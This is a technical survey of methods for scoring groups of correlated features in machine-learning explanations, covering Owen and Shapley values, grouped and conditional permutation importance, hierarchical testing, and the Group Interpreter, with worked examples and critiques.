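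An equivalent calculation has two steps. The first computes the score the group would get if represented by each subset of its members. The second applies the Shapley formula to these scores to divide the group's full score among its members. In h with conditional removal, the group scores 1 with either copy or both, and 0 with neither, so each copy gets 1/2. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this method for models of networks that change over time, treating each event as a group of features. It estimates both steps by sampling, so the amount of computation is proportional to the product of the two sample sizes and does not grow exponentially with the number of events and features.

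Even without sampling, the Owen value needs far fewer terms than the Shapley value. With 50 features in five groups of ten, the formula has 2⁴ × 2⁹ = 8,192 terms per feature, compared with 2⁴⁹ for the Shapley value.

### Faster algorithms for trees and images

Decision trees require even less computation, because a single tree often uses only a few of the features. A feature's Shapley or Owen value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for the individual trees, and under marginal removal, a feature scores 0 in any tree that does not use it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) applies this to CatBoost, a program that builds symmetric trees, in which all the branches at one level test the same condition, so the number of features in each tree is no larger than its depth. The paper derives an explicit formula for marginal Shapley and Owen values that uses only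 the model's internal parameters.

The same paper also warns about a popular version of the TreeSHAP algorithm that approximates conditional removal by following the tree's branches. In the paper's example, two trees compute the same function and have the same marginal Shapley values, but this version of TreeSHAP ranks their features differently.

*Interpretation with baseline shapley value for feature groups on tree models* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents BGShapTree, an algorithm that scores any chosen group of features. It hides features by replacing their values with those from a fixed reference input. A tree outputs the value of the leaf that the input reaches, and each leaf accepts a range of values for each feature on its path. For each leaf, the algorithm finds which mixtures of the real and reference inputs would reach it, and uses a formula to add up their weights. The time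 for one group grows with the number of leaves times the number of features, not exponentially.

BGShapTree treats the chosen group as one player and each remaining feature as a separate player, so it does not compute groupShapley, and the scores of several groups need not add up to the prediction. Suppose a model multiplies four features, all equal to 1, and the reference input is all zeros. A group of two features adds 1 only if it joins after both of the others, which happens in a third of the orders. If the four features form two pairs, each pair therefore scores 1/3, and the scores total 2/3 although the output is 1. groupShapley gives each pair 1/2.

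Xu and colleagues used BGShapTree to search for the most important 30% of features in random forests on 20 datasets. They kept the selected features and replaced the rest with random values. Accuracy then averaged 0.796 with the features chosen by BGShapTree and 0.758 with those chosen by TreeSHAP. A search using groupShapley's importance measure finished within 72 hours on only four datasets. We can infer little from this about groupShapley's normal use, in which the analyst fixes a small number of groups in advance.

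Images have too many pixels for a single level of groups. *ShapBPT* (2026) starts with the whole image, repeatedly splits each region in two, and applies the Owen value at each split by measuring what each half adds with and without the other. When the algorithm reaches a limit on the number of model evaluations, it divides each region's remaining score evenly among its pixels. Without a limit, each extra level of splits multiplies the number of evaluations by about four. For a balanced tree with 1,024 final regions, the paper's formula gives about 700,000 evaluations, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of regions.

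The result also depends on how the features are divided into groups. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) note that current software for Shapley explanations includes the Owen value, but show that common ways of dividing an image violate consistency properties that a hierarchy of groups should have. In their experiments on images and tabular data, a division designed to satisfy these properties gave more accurate attributions.

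### Which member does the model use?

Group scores hide which member of a group the model relies on. For example, the models 2x1 + x3 and x1 + x2 + x3 both give the pair x1 and x2 a score of 2. Jullum and colleagues accept that groupShapley generally does not support conclusions about single features, but they regard this as a strength in most situations because it keeps explanations simple. They suggest leaving a few features of special interest ungrouped.

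That works for a feature that is independent of the others, but not for a copy of another feature. Taking x1 out of the pair puts the two copies in separate groups, and conditional removal again splits the credit between them.

The Owen value with marginal removal shows which column the model uses. It divides the pair's score of 2 into 2 and 0 for the first model and into 1 and 1 for the second. Conditional removal gives 1 and 1 for both models, so it cannot show this. The two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues used in their credit card experiments, requires less computation but can also mislead. It scores the members as if their group were alone and divides the rest of the group's score evenly among them. In the model h, neither copy adds anything without x3, so the method gives each copy 1/2 even under marginal removal, although h does not use x2.

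Retraining can change the marginal division while the group score barely changes. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend their stability limit to a single feature's marginal Owen value when the groups are independent, but only if the feature is alone in its group or the group's members are independent of each other. Copies meet neither condition. An analyst can report the group score as the contribution of the shared information and the marginal Owen values as a description of the current model.

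The division is also worth checking when a group's score is close to zero. In the earlier example, where a lender's model subtracts spending from income, the group scored 0, but the marginal Owen values of its two features are 1 and −1.

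## Measuring and testing a group's importance across a dataset

The group scores in the previous section mostly explain single predictions. A biologist who asks whether a pathway matters for a disease needs one score for the whole dataset and a test of whether it differs from zero by more than chance.

### Shuffling a whole group

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is the rise in prediction error after the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the test rows. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, extended the measure to groups. For a group J,

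I(J) = E[(Y − f(X with J shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

Every column in the group gets the same shuffle, so each row receives the group's values from one other row. This preserves the relationships among the group's features but breaks their link to the output and to features outside the group.

Suppose f is the best possible predictor and consists of a part f_J that uses only the group plus a part that uses only the other features. Gregorutti and colleagues prove that in this case

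I(J) = 2 × Var(f_J)

The factor of 2 appears because shuffling replaces f_J with an independent draw from the same distribution, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

This formula shows why a correlated group can score higher than the sum of its members' scores. Let f = x1 + x2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Shuffling either feature alone raises the error by 2, so the two scores add up to 4. The variance of x1 + x2 is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and the pair scores twice that, 7.6. The features tend to be high or low together, so shuffling them together produces errors that usually have the same sign and add up. In the model x1 − x2, the errors mostly cancel, and the pair scores only 0.4.

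The gap between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores widens in larger groups. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated features with correlations of 0.9, each equally related to the output. Their formula gives a score of 1.62 to one such feature on its own. A group of 16 scores 1.79, but its members' scores add up to only 0.12, because the best predictor spreads its weight over all of them. Random forests trained on 1,000 samples showed the same pattern.

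The sum can also be too high. In a simulation where only one feature in a correlated group mattered, the forests assigned some importance to the others as well, and the sum exceeded the group's score. The covariances printed for this simulation cannot all hold at once, so its exact design is unclear. Interactions also inflate the sum. In the earlier model h = 2 × x1 × x3, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, shuffling x1 alone, x3 alone or both together raises the error by 8, so adding the two single scores counts the interaction twice.

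### Shuffling only what the other features cannot predict

Permutation importance uses marginal removal, so it creates impossible rows whenever the group is correlated with features outside it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reports simulations in which correlation between two features raised their importance in random forests, and restricting the shuffles to plausible values lowered the scores.

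Conditional permutation shuffles only the part of a feature that the others cannot predict:

1. Train the main model and record its error on each test row.
2. Train a second model to predict xⱼ from all the other features.
3. Subtract this prediction from the actual xⱼ in each test row, which leaves a residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add them back to the predictions. Each row now has a new xⱼ that fits its other features.
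5. Run the main model on the new rows. The average rise in error is the score.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that this method works when each feature is a function of the others plus independent noise, as in normally distributed data. A yes-or-no feature doesn't meet this condition. For example, adding another row's residual of 0.4 to the feature's predicted value of 0.7 gives 1.1, but the feature can only be 0 or 1.

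For the model x1 + x2, where the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction of x1 is 0.9 × x2, and the residual has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The conditional score of x1 is therefore 0.38 instead of 2, and for exact copies it is 0. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls this an underestimate. Like leave-one-out, the score measures only what x1 contributes beyond x2.

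*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes testing whether a feature x1 is informative at all by removing x1 and all the features correlated with it, then putting x1 back and measuring the gain in accuracy. Every redundant copy of a feature gets full credit this way, so the scores identify informative features, but their sum is not meaningful.

Conditional permutation is close to dropping the feature and retraining, and some papers treat the two as estimates of the same quantity. Under squared error, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the permutation score is twice the score from retraining, for the same reason that the 2 appears in the formula above. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition to remove the difference.

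Conditional permutation has an advantage over retraining for finding irrelevant features. An irrelevant feature's score tends to zero if either the main model learns not to use it or the second model reproduces it correctly. Retraining compares two separately fitted models, whose errors may not cancel. In a linear model with normally distributed features, the bias for an irrelevant feature shrinks as 1/n² with conditional permutation and as 1/n with retraining, where n is the number of training samples.

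### BCPI turns the group score into a test

When many features are highly correlated, nearly all their conditional scores vanish. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, therefore propose block-based conditional permutation importance (BCPI), which applies conditional permutation to whole groups that the user defines in advance.

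BCPI uses a random forest to predict all the features in the group from the features in the other groups. It shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the forest's predictions and runs the main model, by default a neural network, on the result. It then measures the rise in squared error for each test row. The test statistic z is the average rise divided by its standard error. BCPI compares z with a standard normal distribution to get a p-value, the probability of a z at least this large if the group adds nothing.

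Chamma and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 samples with ten groups of five features. Correlations were 0.8 within groups and between 0 and 0.8 across them, and only five groups affected the output. BCPI with a neural network kept false positives at the intended 5%. Ordinary permutation with the same network produced too many false positives when the groups were strongly correlated. BCPI with a random forest as the main model did better than ordinary permutation but still exceeded 5% under strong correlation, possibly because the forest predicted less well. The forest explained about 80% of the variance, compared with 95% for the network.

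They also predicted the ages of 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers from brain scans and social data. Most groups of brain measurements were significant at p < 0.001. Lifestyle and education were too, so they added information beyond the scans. Dropping the groups that were not significant barely changed accuracy, with an average error of 2.9 years.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. When the group is irrelevant, the average rise and its standard error both shrink towards zero, so their ratio, z, need not follow a normal distribution, although Chamma and colleagues state that it does. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who include one of BCPI's inventors, point out that the original argument for conditional permutation overlooked this.

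In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) solve the same problem with retraining by measuring the full model's accuracy on one part of the data and the reduced model's accuracy on another. The difference then still varies randomly when the true importance is zero, so a test based on the normal distribution is valid in large samples. They also suggest testing whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold, since a large enough sample can make even a trivial contribution statistically significant.

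Splitting the data makes real effects harder to detect. In simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with 100 features, the split test had little power and needed a large sample to control false positives. They propose either widening the standard error by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows, or using the Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks to compare the errors on each row before and after the shuffle. The Wilcoxon test's false-positive rate can exceed the chosen level by at most the distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions of the feature. On breast cancer data with an added irrelevant feature, the test with the wider standard error made no discoveries, while the Wilcoxon test made some and still controlled false positives on the added feature.

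### Hierarchical-CPI tests every group in a tree

BCPI needs the groups in advance, and a badly chosen group can hide where the signal lies. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (Paillard, Collas and colleagues, 2025) presents Hierarchical-CPI, which instead tests all the groups in a clustering tree. For p features, the tree has 2p − 1 nodes, from single features up to the full set.

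1. Build the tree from the features.
2. Split the rows into K parts. For each part, train the model on the rest and compute the conditional permutation score of every node on the part left out.
3. Apply a t-test to each node's K scores to get a p-value.
4. Raise each p-value to the largest value among the node and all the larger groups that contain it.
5. Multiply by p, the number of features.

The procedure aims to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false discovery. Under step 4, a group can be significant only if every group above it is. Any false discovery therefore requires a false positive for at least one of the largest irrelevant groups, those that no other irrelevant group contains. These groups do not overlap, so there are at most p of them. If each has a false-positive probability of at most α/p, the probability of any false discovery is at most α.

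This argument requires the p-values from step 3 to be valid. Paillard and colleagues rely on the earlier work on conditional permutation for this, which leaves the gap described above. The t-test also treats the K scores as independent, although the models behind them share most of their training data. In simulations with 400 samples and 124 features in five correlated blocks, however, Hierarchical-CPI controlled the family-wise error rate even at very high correlations, and it ranked the relevant features as well as ordinary conditional permutation did.

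The method's benefit is clearest on brain scans from 1,616 people, some healthy and others with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The features were the grey matter densities of 116 brain regions. The left and right caudate were significant as a pair for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from mild impairment, but neither was significant alone because their correlation of 0.84 cancelled their individual scores. The hippocampi, which are known to shrink in Alzheimer's disease, were also significant.

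An optional step passes importance down the tree so that two child nodes' scores add up to their parent's. Paillard and colleagues applied it to brainwave recordings from 1,234 people with their eyes open or closed. The 442 features all had correlations above 0.9, and none was significant until the step was added, when 55 became significant. A model using only these 55 kept 96% of the full model's performance. Most of the importance fell on waves of about 10 Hz at the back of the head, which are known to strengthen when people close their eyes.

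The extra step has no proof of error control, and its printed formula doesn't match the text. For example, if a parent scores 10 and its two children score 3 and 0, only the first child's score might be above the method's threshold. In that case, according to the text, the second child keeps its 0 to avoid false positives, but the formula gives it the remaining 7. Users would need to check which rule the software applies.

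### Group scores that do not remove anything

A generalized additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, sometimes with interaction terms. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, score a group by the average size of its combined contribution:

I_G = average over all rows of |f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k)|

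Computing this score requires no shuffling or retraining, and the analyst can choose the groups after training. Unlike grouped permutation importance, a group's score can never exceed the sum of its members' scores. If two features are exact copies, the training method gives each one half of the signal, so the pair scores twice as high as either feature.

A group of features with opposing effects can score near zero even when it determines the output. In one simulation, the label was 1 when x was greater than z. When x and z were independent, the pair scored slightly higher than either feature. When z was x plus a little noise, the pair scored lower than either feature, and its score fell to zero as the correlation approached one. Yet Bosschieter and colleagues report almost perfect predictions in all these simulations, and the models had no other features to use.

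In a study of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents, five of nine feature groups scored higher than the best single feature. The life events and trauma group ranked first, although its many correlated features had fairly low scores individually. In a study of 105,336 hip replacements, a group of community factors such as income and education scored about eight times as high as race in predicting death within 90 days.

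That comparison favours the group, because k independent features with equally strong effects together score about √k times as much as one of them. Bosschieter and colleagues say that larger groups do not get inflated scores, which is true when the extra features are noise. The method also has no significance test, and its formula leaves out interactions.

BlockCIR, the group score in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, measures how consistently features move in the same direction as the model's output. It first centres each feature and the output on the midpoint between their quartiles. It then multiplies each feature's deviation by the output's deviation in every row. With N as the sum of these products over the group and all rows, and D as the sum of their absolute values,

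CIR(G) = ½ × (1 + N/D)

A score of 1 means that the features always move with the output, 0 means that they always move against it, and 0.5 means no overall direction. Adding a copy doubles both N and D, so the score does not change. But a group that contains a feature and its negative always scores 0.5, however informative they are. The paper also gives a supposedly equivalent formula that would score this group 1. The two formulas agree for single features but not for groups in general.

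BlockCIR's main strength is speed, because it reads the data once and never reruns the model. On a gene-expression dataset, using 20% of the rows cut the time from 42.9 to 7.9 seconds. The single-feature version selects features less well than slower methods do. Models restricted to its top eight features averaged 0.62 accuracy, compared with 0.77 for permutation importance. Like the score for additive models, BlockCIR has no error control.

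The table compares the four scores for normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, calculated from the definitions.

| Score | x1 + x2: each feature | x1 + x2: pair | x1 − x2: each feature | x1 − x2: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 7.6 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| Average size of contribution | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
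| BlockCIR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.50 |

### Importance to a model and importance in the population

A trained model can depend on a feature that isn't needed for prediction. The earlier model f = 2x1 + x3 depends on x1, for example, even though x2 is a copy of x1. Permutation importance measures how much the trained model depends on a feature, whereas Williamson and colleagues define a group's importance in the population as the accuracy that the best possible predictor loses when it can no longer use the group. By that definition, x1 and x2 each have zero importance because the other copy is still available, but the pair has nonzero importance.

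Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out when the two kinds of importance agree. For the fitted kind, they use a method that trains many small models on random subsets of rows and features. It compares the average prediction of all the models with the average of those that never saw the group. Under squared error, they show that

fitted importance − population importance = error of the reduced model − error of the full model

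where each error is the mean squared distance from the best predictor with the same features. The two kinds of importance converge if both models approach their best versions quickly enough.

With 1,000 samples, the choice of model made a large difference. A feature's population importance was 0.071. Its importance was also 0.071 to a logistic regression, which matched how the data were generated, but 0.057 to a linear model. Estimates from random forests averaged between 0.036 and 0.054, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the population value at most 8% of the time, so a narrow interval around a fitted model's score can be far from the population importance.

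Zhao and Williamson then simulated 800 features in 14 overlapping groups, three of which contained all the signal. Both methods detected these three in all 500 repetitions and rarely flagged any other. But the fitted method gave the three groups identical scores. The groups shared features, so leaving out any one of them also left out all the small models that used the other two.

On real data from 611 HIV viruses, both methods identified the same three groups as among the most important for predicting resistance to an antibody. These were the antibody's binding site, the sites where the virus attaches to cells, and exposed parts of the virus's surface. The methods' results matched less closely for single features, probably because the predictive information was spread over many correlated features.

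### When the same data define the groups

The tests above assume the groups were fixed before the analysis. If an analyst uses the output to form them, for example by joining features that seem to predict it together, the groups will fit chance patterns in the sample. Testing them on the same rows will then make those patterns look real. Trying several groupings and reporting the best has a similar effect. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real signal, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

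Clustering the features without looking at the output is much safer but does not remove the problem entirely. Hierarchical-CPI builds its tree from all the rows, including those it later uses for testing, while its proof treats the tree as given. A new sample could also produce a different tree, which might not contain a group that was significant in the first. Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that clustering adds randomness and suggest repeating it on random subsets of the data and combining the results.

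Analysts can avoid the problem by forming groups on one part of the data and testing them on another, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step. Groups taken from published sources, such as gene pathways, don't require a split. But Chamma and colleagues warn that predefined groups can lead to poor inference if the important features are scattered across all of them.

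## Learning the groups separately for each input

Most of the methods so far sort the features into groups once and use the same groups for every input. But features can overlap differently from one input to the next. Two genes may rise and fall together in smokers but not in non-smokers, and the pixels that outline a shoe differ from those that outline a shirt. Masoomi and colleagues designed the Group Interpreter to form new groups for each input. It extends earlier neural networks that select individual features for each input.

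### Selecting single features for each input

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018) introduced L2X, which explains a prediction by selecting a fixed number of features, such as ten words from a movie review. A selector network takes the input and picks a set S. The training objective is to maximise I(X_S;Y), where Y is the output of the model being explained.

Calculating I(X_S;Y) requires the true probabilities P(Y|X_S) for every possible set, which are usually unknown. L2X replaces them with the predictions Q(Y|X_S) of a second network, which receives the selected features and zeros in place of the rest:

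I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = H(Y) + E[log₂ P(Y|X_S)] ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y|X_S)]

The inequality holds because the average gap between log₂ P and log₂ Q is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information. H(Y) does not depend on either network, so L2X trains both networks to make Q predict Y as well as possible.

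Suppose Y is a fair coin and the selected feature matches it 90% of the time, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If Q is based on an incorrect match rate of 80%, the bound is 0.48 bits. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X maximises mutual information only when the second network has learned the correct probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. The reviews averaged 231 words. When the model was given only the ten words that L2X selected, its classification matched the one for the full review over 90% of the time. People who read only those words agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews. L2X can also select from predefined groups of words, such as sentences, and the model's classification stayed the same for roughly 85% of reviews when it was given only one selected sentence.

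L2X selects the same number of features for every input. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, removed this limit. Zhong and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware INVASE*, describe the goal as finding the smallest set of features that leaves the distribution of Y the same as if all the features were known. INVASE trains three networks. The selector proposes a set, the predictor uses that set to predict Y, and the baseline predicts Y from all the features. The selector then receives a reward:

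reward = (baseline's error − predictor's error) − λ × (number of selected features)

Zhong and Zhang's printed formula has the opposite sign on the difference in errors. This is probably a misprint, because it would reward poor predictions. During training, the selector tries different sets and becomes more likely to select those that receive high rewards.

Neither method shows which features repeat each other. If x1 and x2 are copies, selecting the second adds another λ to INVASE's penalty without improving the prediction, so INVASE tends to leave one out. L2X's objective also favors a feature that adds information over a copy.

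### How the Group Interpreter works

The Group Interpreter sorts d features into k groups and selects m of the groups. It processes each input x in five steps:

1. A network reads x and produces a membership matrix G with k rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if feature j belongs to group i, and 0 otherwise. Each column contains a single 1, so the groups do not overlap.
2. The method adds up the features in each group, which gives k sums, z = Gx.
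3. It writes each sum back into the positions of the group's members, which gives x̂ = Gᵀz.
4. Another network reads z and produces a selector s, a list of k zeros and ones with m ones.
5. The method sets the sums of the unselected groups to zero and writes the result back in the same way, which gives x̄ = Gᵀ(z ⊙ s). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Training aims to maximise

I(X̂;X) + λI(X̄;Y)

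The first term measures how much information about the input remains after summing, and corresponds to the paper's definition of representation redundancy. The second term measures how much information the selected sums contain about the output, and corresponds to relevant redundancy. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Consider an example with four features and two groups, one of which is selected. A and B are independent standard normal variables. Features x1 and x2 both equal A, x3 and x4 both equal B, and Y is 1 when A is positive. The table shows the results for an input with A = 1.5 and B = −0.5 under two possible groupings, assuming each grouping applies to every input.

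| Quantity | Groups {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} | Groups {x1, x3} and {x2, x4} |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Sums z | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| x̂ | (3, 3, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Best reconstruction of x from x̂ | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared error of the reconstruction | 0 | 4 |
| Selector s | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x̄ | (3, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
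| Best estimate of the probability that Y = 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

When the copies are grouped together, halving each sum recovers the input exactly. The other grouping gives the sum A + B twice, so the best guess for each feature is half that sum, and the sign of A remains uncertain.

### From the objective to a loss

Masoomi and colleagues apply the L2X bound to both terms:

I(X̂;X) ≥ H(X) + E[log Q_R(X|X̂)]

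I(X̄;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q_P(Y|X̄)]

Q_R comes from a network that reconstructs the input, and Q_P from a network that predicts the output. The two entropies are constants, so training can ignore them. If Q_R treats the errors of the reconstruction r(x̂) as normally distributed with a fixed variance σ², then

log Q_R(x|x̂) = −‖x − r(x̂)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Maximising the first bound is then the same as minimising the squared error. The full loss, summed over the training inputs, is

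‖x − r(x̂)‖² − λ Σ p(y) log Q_P(y|x̄), with the inner sum over the possible outputs y

The variance only rescales λ. With base-2 logarithms, the loss for the example input is 0 when the copies are in the same group and 4 + 0.40λ for the other grouping.

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each guided by how a tiny change would affect the loss. Moving a feature from one group to another is a jump, so a tiny change has no effect or a sudden one. Both L2X and the Group Interpreter avoid this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random choice. For each feature, the network outputs a probability pᵢ for each group. The method then draws random numbers uᵢ between 0 and 1 and calculates

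Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + εᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((log pⱼ + εⱼ)/τ), with εᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

The logarithms are natural, and the sum runs over all k groups. Suppose a feature has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two groups, and the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.8. The noise terms are then 0.37 and 1.50. With the temperature τ set to 1, the feature's membership is (0.43, 0.57). With τ = 0.1, the value Masoomi and colleagues used, it is (0.05, 0.95), which is close to a definite choice of the second group. Over many draws, the first group gets the larger membership 70% of the time.

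The selector makes m such draws and keeps each group's largest value across them. It can select fewer than m groups during training because two draws may pick the same one. To explain an input after training, the method uses the most probable G and s.

### What the theorems prove

Masoomi and colleagues support the objective with two theorems. Theorem 1 states that I(X̂;X) reaches its maximum, I(X;X), exactly when

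I(X;X|Z) = 0

In other words, the reconstruction keeps everything exactly when every feature is representation redundant with respect to the group sums Z. Theorem 2 states that I(X̄;Y) reaches I(X;Y) exactly when

I(X;Y|Z ⊙ s) = 0

This means that the features add nothing about the output once the selected sums are known. If the features are discrete and the grouping is the same for every input, both theorems follow from the chain rule, because the sums are calculated from X:

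I(X;X) = I(Z;X) + I(X;X|Z)

I(X;Y) = I(Z ⊙ s;Y) + I(X;Y|Z ⊙ s)

The left-hand sides are fixed by the data, so the first term on the right reaches the total exactly when the second is zero.

A reviewer of Masoomi and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, doubted that compressed features could ever reach the objective's maximum. The team replied that the theorems give a reason to maximise the objective but do not guarantee that training reaches the maximum.

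The maximum usually cannot be reached when features are not exact copies. Suppose a group contains two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The best reconstruction gives each feature half the sum, and the average squared error is 1 − ρ. The error is 0.1 when the correlation is 0.9, and 1 when the features are independent. Training therefore still favours groups of similar features, even though some information is always lost.

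Continuous features cause a deeper problem. Specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many bits, so I(X;X) is infinite. If x1 and x2 are independent and continuous, their exact sum also gives infinite information about the pair, although it determines neither of them. The first term has then reached its maximum, infinity, while I(X;X|Z) is far from zero, so Theorem 1 is false in this case. The squared error in the actual loss is finite and still separates good groupings from bad ones. Theorem 2 does not have this problem when Y has finitely many classes, because I(X;Y) is then finite.

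Theorem 1 can also fail when the network chooses the groups separately for each input, which is the main purpose of the method. Suppose the features are four independent fair coins with values 1 and −1, and the network always puts the 1s in one group and the −1s in the other. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the sums are 2 and −2, and x̂ is (2, −2, 2, −2). The signs in x̂ determine all four coins, so I(X̂;X) reaches its maximum of 4 bits, even though the coins share no information. The sums determine only how many coins show 1, and the rest of the information comes from the choice of groups. A low loss can therefore mean that the network grouped features with similar values in one input rather than features that carry the same information.

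Even when both theorems hold, the features in a group need not be redundant with each other. If x1 is 0 or 1 and x2 is independently 0 or 2, their sum is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value determines both features. So each feature is redundant given the sum, even though neither is redundant given the other.

### Opposite features cancel out

Suppose x2 = −x1. Each feature determines the other, so they are as redundant as exact copies. But their sum is 0 for every input, so putting them in one group loses the information in both. If Y depends on the sign of x1, the group contains no information about Y.

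The formula 1 − ρ gives this pair an error of 2, the maximum, so training will tend to keep the two features in separate groups. If the selector can choose only one group, it may then keep one feature and drop the other, which the Group Interpreter was supposed to avoid. The result also depends on the balance within the group, since adding a third feature equal to x1 makes the sum x1 again and no information is lost.

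Another reviewer raised this limitation for gene expression, where some genes rise as others fall and arguably belong in the same group. One solution is to allow entries of −1 in G, so that the group computes x1 − x2 = 2x1. Reversing the sign of x2 before training would also work, but only if the two features have opposite values in every input.

### Results on simulated data

Masoomi and colleagues built nine datasets by combining three patterns of correlation among four features with three rules for the output. The first pattern pairs x1 with x2 and x3 with x4. The second pairs x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, and the third groups x1, x3 and x4 and leaves x2 alone. The output depends on x1 × x3, on the sum of the four squares, or on a sum of four different functions, one per feature. When the Group Interpreter kept all its groups, it recovered the groups built into the data with at least 99%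 accuracy, so its groups did not simply reflect chance similarities like those in the coin example.

In three more datasets, half of the inputs follow the first pattern and half follow the second. An input such as (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) suggests the first pairing, while (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) suggests the second. Any single grouping would be wrong for half of the inputs. The table gives the percentage of outputs each method predicted correctly. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.

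| Method | Average over the nine datasets | Mixed pattern, product | Mixed pattern, squares | Mixed pattern, four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Interpreter | 98.9 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.2 |
| L2X | 92.5 | 88 | 99.7 | 93 |
| SHAP | 91.0 | 89.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| INVASE | 79.0 | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Lasso | 73.4 | 74 | 58 | 81 |

The Group Interpreter did best on all three mixed datasets, although its lead over L2X for the sum of squares was only 0.3 points. Its advantage on the nine simpler datasets may be smaller than it appears in the table. In separate results where it had to drop at least one group, its accuracy averaged 94.5%, only two points above L2X.

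The lasso reached 100% on two of the nine datasets, both of which used the product rule. When a reviewer asked why, Masoomi and colleagues replied that the lasso does well when the correlations are the same for all inputs. That does not explain how a linear model could learn a product. A more likely reason is that x1 and x3 are correlated in both datasets. If they are nearly equal, their product is almost always positive, so almost every label is 1 and a model that always predicts 1 is almost always right. On the mixed data, the same guess would be right about 75% of the time, and the lasso scored 74%.

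### Results on images and genes

Masoomi and colleagues also tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The Group Interpreter divided each image's pixels into two groups and selected one. Its accuracy on all ten digits was 91.6%, compared with 80.5% for L2X and 77.9% for INVASE. SHAP reached 90.8%, and OSCAR, a regression method that learns one grouping for the whole dataset, reached 90.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, the lasso did best with 96.7%, and the Group Interpreter came sixth of nine methods with 94.6%.

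The digit result is hard to interpret. Because the method selects only one group, x̄ has the same number in every selected pixel and 0 elsewhere. Apart from that number, the classifier can distinguish a 3 from an 8 only by the shape of the group. The network that chooses this shape takes the whole image as input, so the shape may encode which digit the image shows.

In the paper's pictures, the selected pixels trace the digits and clothes much more clearly than those selected by other methods. Masoomi and colleagues take this as evidence that their method found equally important pixels. But grouping pixels by brightness would produce the same outlines, just as the coin example grouped equal values.

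The gene-expression test used data on 439 genes from COPDGene, a study of chronic lung disease, to predict whether each person smoked. The training set had 1,500 people and the test set had 407. For every number of selected features, the Group Interpreter was more accurate than the competing methods, including a version of the lasso that used groups of genes known from biology.

They then ranked the genes by how often the method selected them and compared the rankings with published sets of genes involved in immune responses. Genes from 20 of these sets appeared among the top-ranked genes for smokers more often than expected by chance, at a false discovery rate of 10%, while no set did for non-smokers. This suggests that the method picked up a real biological signal in smokers, but the analysis ranked single genes and did not test whether the genes in a group are redundant.

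The reviewer who raised the problem of opposite genes also argued that test accuracy alone cannot show whether the groups are meaningful. The reviewer would have found it convincing to see a set of genes that are correlated and grouped together in smokers but uncorrelated and ungrouped in non-smokers. The final assessment by NeurIPS (2020) recommended weak acceptance and asked for stronger validation on gene expression and a comparison with attention-based methods, which learn where in an input to focus. The published paper includes an analysis of immune genes and an attention-based method, but not the comparison of correlations that the reviewer wanted.

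### Explaining a trained model instead of the data

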